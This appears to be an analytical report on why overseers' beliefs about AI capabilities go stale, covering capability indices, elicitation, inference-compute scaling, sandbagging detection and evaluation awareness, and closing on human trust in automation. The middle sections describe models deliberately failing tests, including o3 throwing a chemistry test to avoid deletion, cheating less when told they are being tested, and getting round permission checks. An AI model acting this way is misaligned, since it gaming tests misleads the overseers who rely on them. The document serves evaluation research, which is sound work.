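The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how quickly beliefs about the best AI go out of date. It combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a belief is about 3.5 points behind the frontier after three months and 7 points behind after six. For comparison, GPT-5.4, released seven months after GPT-5, scores 6.5 points higher.

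This lag matters to a company that always switches to the newest model, or to a bank whose attackers can switch to it, but not to someone overseeing a single model that has actually stayed the same.

The steady trend line averages out uneven jumps in the record score. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose twelve times, typically by about 2 points, but once by only 0.3 and once by 6. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter, beating the previous record of 169. At the usual rate, that 5-point gain would have taken more than four months.

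An overseer who last checked the index in mid-May 2026 would have seen GPT-5.5 Pro in the lead at 162. By early November, her estimate of the best score would have been 7 points too low, in line with the trend. After the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it would have been 12 points too low. A colleague who had checked on 8 November would have been 5 points too low the next day. When capabilities rise steadily, the age of a belief is a fair guide to its error, but a sudden jump adds the same error to old and new beliefs.

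Epoch's trend, extended to that week, gave 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the release was at the very top of the expected range. The comparison is approximate because a model's score can change over time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives that model 166, but the November record of 169 belonged to the same model. Epoch also changed how it calculates the index during the year, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A difference of a few points between figures from different months may therefore come partly from changes in the scoring.

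The index also shows how much a product name can cover.

| Name | Version | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 143.0 | 139.6–145.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 145.8 | 144.1–147.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Instant | 143.6 | 141.6–146.2 |
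| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro have scores too close to tell apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 6 points in under four months, faster than the frontier usually moves. The widest gap is between models sold at about the same time. A manager who judges GPT-5.5 by trying GPT-5.5 Instant will underestimate the standard model by 15 points, or about a year of progress.

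### What one score leaves out

An overseer usually needs to know about a particular skill, and an overall score can rank two models in the wrong order for that skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company deciding how closely to watch a coding agent should give more weight to the software engineering scores.

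The index also does not measure safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. According to the announcement, Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A user with harmful aims could get more out of one than the other, despite their equal underlying capability.

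High scores can also lead overseers to overestimate a model's capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Benchmarks may not test for a specific dangerous skill, or an update may add the skill while barely changing the total score. If the total rose from 169 to 174, the storage company's engineer would not know whether her agent can now find a login in an old configuration file. To find out, she would have to lock a folder, leave a login where the agent could reach it, and watch what the agent does.

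## Tests that fail to bring out what a system can do

If the storage company's engineer runs that test and the agent gives up after ten minutes, she learns little, because the agent might have succeeded with a hint, another tool or an hour to work. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, provided the successes are genuine. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test shows and what the system can actually do.

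Nobody can measure exactly how far a test understates a system's capability, since that would require knowing the true capability. Researchers instead test the system in the usual way, test it again with more effort to bring out what it can do, and compare the scores. The difference is a minimum estimate of the shortfall, because another method might raise the score further.

A tester can easily mistake the effects of a bad set-up for a lack of ability in the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra making this mistake in a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

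### What raises a score

The easiest way to raise a score is to change the instructions, for example by asking the model to check its answer and try a different approach. Testers also have to account for refusals, which simple scoring treats as failures even if the model could have done the task. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, which a careless tester might have recorded as the model's failure. AISI warns that the results do not describe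 the public versions of the models, which have their safeguards on.

Tools help because they let a model find its own mistakes. With a command line, for example, a model can run its code and read the error message rather than guess whether the code works. The agent software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, also matters because it can keep a long job from overflowing the context window, which limits how much text the model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the software had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, which let it carry on for millions of tokens.

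Better elicitation can matter more than a better model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in 2024 that performance on certain agent tasks varied much more between elicitation methods than between model versions. Researchers often run all models in the same software to compare them fairly, as *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does, but every model can still perform below its best in that software.

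Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 44. A tester who tries only once will probably conclude that the model cannot do the task.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in AISI's tests, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. At that rate, a test with only one attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time.

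Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic records of agents working on security challenges. The model's success rate on one benchmark, with one attempt per challenge, rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. Some of this gain may be new skill rather than skill the model already had. The distinction matters little to an overseer worried about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it.

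The same experiment shows why the formula for repeated attempts applies to a single task and not to an average across tasks. If the trained model had had a 7.7% chance of solving each challenge, a second attempt would have raised its success rate to 14.8%, but the rate rose only to 9.6%. The model evidently solved some challenges fairly often and others hardly ever, and more attempts help little with the challenges it hardly ever solves.

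### How scores grow with the computing budget

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep token budgets small, since most models soon got stuck and extra tokens rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that the newest models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an ordinary criminal could afford the extra ability.

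Success rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over 5 points. A tester who doubled the budget once would see a score of about 10% and might decide that the model could do little more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with no sign of levelling off.

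McFadyen and colleagues, most of them also at AISI, asked whether this holds outside cybersecurity. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, they told the model after each answer whether it was right. They deliberately used simple methods, so more elaborate ones might reveal more. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level (or above the top of its usual range).

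| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

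The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain has a margin of 11 points either way. The small gain on TerminalBench is also a poor guide to the effect of a larger budget, because the budget rose by less than half and every model was still improving when the test stopped. HealthBench is the real exception, since McFadyen and colleagues multiplied its budget by more than 600 and scores barely rose.

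Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its work. A model gets a signal of whether an attempted break-in worked, but not of whether a medical answer is right. Outside feedback can supply that signal. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not.

Even within cybersecurity, spending more does not always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated what finished runs would have scored under a lower spending limit. Larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully raise them on a test of defensive work. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest some software engineering tasks may not benefit from larger budgets.

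### How a belief goes stale when the weights stay the same

AISI often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An overseer who had read only the first result might reasonably have assumed that a full day's hacking was beyond any AI. The second result would have made that belief obsolete, even though no model had changed.

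The overseer's belief was wrong from the start, but it did little harm while nobody knew how to use the extra ability. It can become harmful when someone publishes better agent software or a useful prompt, or when tokens become cheaper. Pinning a version or relying on the provider to announce updates does not help here, because the model itself has not changed.

Whether the discovery affects an overseer depends on who controls the token budget. If the storage company stops its agent after 2 million tokens, the agent will not use 50 million, and the old test may still describe it well. The overseer's belief goes stale when somebody raises the limit. A bank defending itself against other people's agents cannot rely on such a limit, because its attackers choose their own budgets.

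A test that keeps the same token budget from year to year can underestimate each generation of models by more than the last, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. This can make progress look slower than it is. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. An overseer who used the slower trend to decide when to test again would wait too long.

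### Scores that overstate useful ability

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if its successes are genuine, and a model that has seen the answer may succeed without the skill being tested. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tried to avoid this by asking models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one. This kind of test becomes less reliable once its answer is in the training data.

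Benchmarks can also be faulty. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and verified only one. It judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to decide about the other four.

Overestimation can also occur when a test rewards something a user cannot get. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A patient usually cannot tell which answer was the good one.

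Real work is also less tidy than a benchmark. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, for instance by suggesting a promising research direction without designing a workable experiment. (Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.)

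Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A manager relying on the index would have expected work of about the same quality from both. With so few tasks, a handful could account for much of the difference, and GPT-6.2 Astra might do better on another company's work. Still, a tie on the index is weak evidence that two models will be equally useful.

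These results are also lower bounds, because someone with better instructions or software might get acceptable work from GPT-6.2 Astra, just as someone might get more out of a model in a hacking test. A result that takes weeks of expert effort to produce may be the important one for an overseer guarding against misuse, but it is little help to an employer who wants to rely on a model and needs to know what it will do in ordinary use.

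Hacking tests can err in this direction as well. Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems. The network without a planted way in is a harder test, so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes there weaken that objection but do not remove it.

### How much elicitation is enough

Testing costs money, and a tester can always try one more prompt or a larger budget. Irregular addresses this by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, the tester pays for long runs in which the model has already gone wrong. The cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, and in March AISI suggested setting the budget there.

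AISI later proposed finding a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. The two rules can lead to different budgets. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs at $2 each, 30% at $10 and 36% at $40. The cost per success is $40, then about $33, then about $111. Under the first rule, the tester should stop at $10. But if the last 6 percentage points come from tasks the model never solves on a smaller budget, the tester should continue under the second rule, and those tasks may be the ones that matter most for safety.

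The first rule helps predict what a thief who wants value for money will do, but it is a poor guide to a government's hackers, who may care much more about one particular target than about the average cost of a break-in. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report the whole curve so that it covers both what anyone could do cheaply and what well-funded attackers could achieve by spending more. That method seems right to me, but somebody still has to decide how much spending the curve should cover.

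Even a curve that has levelled off can mislead. Two models' curves flattened within the tested range on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A time limit, a cap on the number of turns, or software that loses track of a long job can also flatten a curve.

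Evaluators also differ in what they conclude from failure. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents consistently failed Cybench challenges that needed long-range planning or complex reverse engineering, and called this "a distinct capability ceiling". The failures are good evidence about those agents in that set-up, but claiming a ceiling also requires showing that other methods would not have helped. *Beyond Success Rate* later found that Cybench scores rise with the budget.

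The number of attempts also limits the claim. If an agent fails ten independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. After a hundred failures, the figure falls to about 3%. If the storage agent meets 50 permission errors a day, it would, at that rate, get past an average of 1.5 of them daily.

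After a hundred failures, the engineer could fairly write that this version of the agent, with these tools, instructions and budget, probably gets past a permission error less than 3% of the time, but not that it is unable to. If she had also tried better prompts and larger budgets without improvement, she would have some reason to expect other people to fail too, though she might still want a safety margin. These conclusions assume that the agent was trying to succeed.

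## Systems that underperform on purpose or recognise a test

Suppose the storage company's engineer gives her agent a full hour with the locked folder and the login, and it still stops at the permission error. This failure has four possible explanations, and her log would look the same under each. The agent may be unable to find and use the login. It may be able to, but only with a tool or instruction that she did not supply. It may have refused because its developer trained it not to use logins that nobody gave it. Or it may be sandbagging, which means holding back because this is a test.

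Only the first explanation would justify leaving the agent's deletions unchecked. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from safety refusals, because a sandbagging model suppresses an ability strategically and only in some contexts. To tell the explanations apart, the engineer has to change the test and see how the result changes.

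| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Inability | The agent still fails with better instructions, more time and its safeguards off, and after training on correct examples |
| Poor elicitation | It succeeds with a better tool or a larger budget, whatever the prompt gives as the purpose of the test |
| Refusal | It openly declines to use the login, and succeeds once the developer disables that safeguard |
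| Sandbagging | It does worse when the prompt links success to bad consequences, or its reasoning contains the solution but it submits something else |

The categories can overlap, because people can build underperformance into a model that has no plan of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model only to stop refusing openly may teach it to underperform quietly instead. They add that a careless attempt to remove a dangerous skill may only hide it, and that somebody could deliberately train a model to fail safety tests.

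### Models that researchers told or trained to fail

Most research on sandbagging uses models deliberately made to sandbag, so that researchers can check their methods against a known answer. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general scores. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password, so a researcher can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of recovering hidden abilities in password-locked models and in models whose skills they had suppressed with a different kind of training.

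An instructed model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it accepts that the test matters. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) prompted the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to act as a model with a hidden goal and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, on which it never sandbagged. They then added a note presenting the questions as a test of dangerous capabilities, in which a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. With the note, Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions. On about half of the questions, its reasoning showed doubt about the note, and it nearly always answered those questions honestly.

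The researchers next fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that made the note more credible. Kimi then sandbagged on 96% of the questions that carried the note, and still on none of the others. The documents may have strengthened Kimi's tendency to sandbag as well as its belief in the penalty, but they did not make it underperform in general. The researchers' prompt supplied the motive throughout, so the result does not show how often Kimi would sandbag without being given one.

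Researchers can also give a model a reason to fail without telling it to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompt cues about a test's consequences can make models underperform even if they were never trained to deceive. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test. The model could come across a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

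That case is closer to what overseers fear than a password-locked model is, because o3 connected the threat to the score by itself. But the researchers had written the threat, so the result shows only that a widely used model could sandbag when given a reason, not that it did so in ordinary tests.

### A blind audit of ten models

If an evaluator does not know which models are sandbagging, can they find out? Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, set up a game to test this. A red team trained five versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The other three were benign, but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers. (A practice game with five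 simpler models had gone better, though the blue team missed one sandbagger.)

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Calling every model benign would have been right for three of the five but missed both sandbaggers.

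False accusations become a larger problem when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 2 of 100 models sandbag, and a method catches both but also flags a third of the others. It will flag about 35 models, and only about 6% of those will be sandbaggers. If an evaluator reported every flag as deception, developers would soon stop paying attention.

The game was designed to be hard. The red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the blue team had no written reasoning to check for signs of a plan. A model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if it also adapts to the auditors' methods. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a general detection rate from ten models and one blue team across both games. Their result is good evidence that a competent team can fail to detect sandbagging, but not that most teams would.

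### Recovering the ability or detecting the sandbagging

The most successful method in the game was fine-tuning on correct answers. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration from the test a model was sandbagging on restored the full performance of every sandbagger. One worked example cannot teach a model much chemistry, so if training on it raises the model's score on a chemistry test from 30% to 75%, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Demonstrations from tests on which the models were not sandbagging did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse.

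Benign models sometimes improved after training too, which is why the blue team kept accusing them of sandbagging. An ordinary elicitation gap could also explain a rise after training. But the engineer can correct her belief about the agent's capability without knowing its motive. If her agent uses the login after one demonstration, she should choose safeguards for an agent that can use it. The motive still matters because, if the agent was sandbagging, she has reason to doubt its other test results and its accounts of its own work.

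Fine-tuning also has limits as a check. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may recover the abilities of password-locked models more easily than those of models that sandbag because of goals they acquired in training. Their tests also had clear right answers, whereas an evaluator may have no correct demonstration to train the model on for an open-ended task that no human has done.

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse by disturbing what it learned in training, so if its score rises, the noise may have disrupted something that was holding the score down. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that noise could recover hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues found a related method, which they call fuzzing, promising, but only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. It might not have helped the blue team, who would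 have had to choose the right amount of noise and interpret the result in limited time.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in these activations, such as those associated with deception. In the game, probes correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger across many tests, which made them more useful than reading transcripts. But the probes also responded to habits such as double negatives, and the blue team found it hard to tell which warnings to believe.

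Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in the activity of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They recorded the heads of four open-weight models on 400 questions, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with prompts that gave the models an incentive to answer wrongly. They used four methods to sort the heads into groups that normally vary together. Connections within the groups weakened under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of model and method. The drop was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by no more than 0.24 points.

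They then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. They also used the pattern to improve existing recovery methods, including on models trained to hide a skill. But choosing the heads requires recordings of the model both answering honestly and sandbagging. An evaluator who suspects a model is sandbagging without being told to has no labelled recordings of that behaviour, and heads chosen from instructed sandbagging might not be the right ones.

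### Scores below chance

A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test is a sign of sandbagging that evaluators can look for without access to a model's weights or internal activity. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score close to chance, so someone who does much worse probably knows many of them and is avoiding them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, borrowed this method from psychologists who assess whether people are feigning symptoms.

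A model that guesses every answer on a test of 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3.

| Score out of 100 | Chance that a guesser scores this or lower |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 15 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,300 |

A score of 20 is unremarkable, but a score of 10 needs an explanation other than ignorance, such as sandbagging, an error in the answer key, or software that misreads the model's answers. A score of 25 or more doesn't show whether a model is trying, since a model that could get 80 right but gets only 40 is still well above chance. Cacioli notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

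Cacioli tested the idea on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then after being told to underperform on purpose and act like a much weaker model. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below that. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama on law questions, down from 26.4% normally.

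Qwen and Phi had mostly ignored the instruction, so their results provide little evidence about the test. Llama did change its behaviour, but it chose option E or F 58% of the time, wherever the right answer was, instead of avoiding right answers. In physics, its accuracy on questions whose answer was E rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to be failing. Likewise, in the four-option example, a model that answers B to every question will get about 25 out of 100 if the right answers are evenly spread, the same score as an honest guesser.

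When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. These models could evidently recognise many right answers and avoid them, but the instruction to "deliberately underperform" did not lead them to do so. A positive result from the below-chance test is reliable, but the test missed Llama because it detects only one way of underperforming, which is avoiding right answers.

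Cacioli suggests checking instead whether a model's answers cluster around particular positions, which would have exposed Llama at once. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up that shuffled the options, argues that such a pattern could remain even when a model's accuracy looks normal. However, models also favour some positions when they answer honestly. Phi chose the last option 19% of the time before anyone told it to fail. An evaluator would therefore need the model's honest answers for comparison. More capable models may also underperform in some other way.

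### Recognising a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use, so evaluators also measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

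The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid any ability, because an alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without being able to tell tests from real use, for example if it considers this just as often during real work. Even a model that does recognise a capability test may try its best.

Counting how often models mention tests can also understate how often they recognise them. O'Brien reports earlier AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. An evaluator who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling when it was rising.

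In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call it evaluation gaming when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response. Drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts, they judge that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Sandbagging is evaluation gaming that lowers a capability score. A model can also game a test by behaving better than usual, which gives its overseer a false belief about how it tends to behave, though the overseer may still be right about what it can do.

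*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a change of that kind in Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. In a test environment where it could cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single obvious environment. If the effect is real, an overseer who announced the test would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats, but the model would be no less able to cheat. If the benchmark mistakenly rewarded shortcuts, announcing the test would lower the model's score because the model would behave more honestly.

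Models can also recognise a test without changing their behaviour. Before building their instructed models, Haroen and colleagues put 13 open-weight models in obvious tests where each could avoid a threat, such as being shut down, by misbehaving. The models' reasoning showed that they knew they were being tested, but this did not lead any of them to reliably conceal its behaviour. Most either declined to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved anyway.

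Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether the model's awareness of being evaluated influenced what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such a score means that the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because a more careful answer and a deliberately wrong one could both count towards the 43%.

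An evaluator can check whether awareness of being tested is lowering a model's capability score by giving it the same questions with and without signs of a test, and with and without consequences for a high score. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the lower one is a poor estimate of what the model can do. Matching scores are some evidence that awareness isn't lowering the result, though the model may have recognised the version meant to look like ordinary use as a test.

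### Evidence from deployed models

Public evidence that deployed models sandbag unprompted is weak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* by the law firm CMS (2026), the report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did it spontaneously.

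Later models might differ. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. The monitoring found the model getting round broken permission checks and safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, so it could detect at least some uncommon misbehaviour. But Anthropic was assessing its own product. It also found the model unusually good at controlling the content of its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

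These negative findings do not prove that no models sandbag, because the blind audit showed that skilled people can miss a sandbagger. But today's models still do much of their difficult reasoning in text that monitors can read, and a model that planned to fail would often have to do that planning there. Widespread sandbagging should also make models look more capable in use than in tests, yet in Epoch AI's trials with its own work, the leading models did worse than their benchmark scores suggested. That is evidence against a general habit of underperforming, but not against underperforming only on tests of dangerous skills, because few users would ever try out those skills.

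An overseer can therefore be confident that current models are able to sandbag when someone instructs or trains them to, and fairly confident that some will when a prompt gives them a reason. It is still unknown whether any deployed model sandbags without any of these. The storage company's engineer can check her own agent without settling that question. If her provider allows fine-tuning, she can fine-tune a copy of the agent on one correct solution, lock the folder again and see whether the copy still stops at the permission error.

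## How people form, keep and revise beliefs about automation

If the fine-tuned copy uses the login, the storage company's engineer has good evidence that her belief about the agent was wrong. She still has to notice the evidence, accept it and work out what else the agent might be able to do. Psychologists have studied these steps for decades, mostly in drivers and pilots, and more recently in users of language models. Many of their experiments give people a description of a system and some time with it, with little further help, then measure what they believe about it.

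### First descriptions and early experience

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how much the first description a driver gets of a system matters. They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different account of the same adaptive cruise control. One account was correct, one was idealised (it left out problems the drivers would meet) and one was overcritical (it added problems that never occurred). Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives the results in detail.

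A questionnaire measured what the drivers believed about the system. To measure their alertness, the researchers gave them a visual side task to do while driving. A driver who expects trouble should do less of the side task.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Alertness where the system might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the side task in advance |
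| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after meeting the problem once |
| Overcritical | Rose steadily from a lower start | Drivers were less alert by the second drive |

With experience, the other two groups' beliefs moved towards those of the correctly informed group. This is encouraging, but the drivers given the idealised description learned about each problem by encountering it, which is much more dangerous on a motorway than in a simulator.

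In the simulator, problems that drivers had read about but never met tended to fade from their answers, which made their beliefs more accurate because those problems did not exist. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Limits that never came up on the route also faded from their answers, but these limits were real, so the drivers' beliefs became less accurate. The fading appeared in both experiments, but they belong to the same research project and cover only 66 drivers in total. They show that drivers tend to forget problems they don't meet, but not how fast an ordinary owner forgets them.

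Learning on the road followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Suppose a driver makes 100 mistakes on her first drive and each doubling removes a quarter of them. She will make 75 on her second drive, 56 on her fourth and 42 on her eighth, so each extra drive helps less than the one before. In the study, learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. A driver whose car changes after that already has settled beliefs about it. The car in the study stayed the same, so the study did not test whether drivers would revise those beliefs.

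The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in mental models of ADAS in relation to quantity and quality of exposure* compared two groups of drivers over four simulator sessions. One group faced only routine situations that cruise control cannot handle, while the other also faced rare ones. The drivers understood the system better as they used it more.

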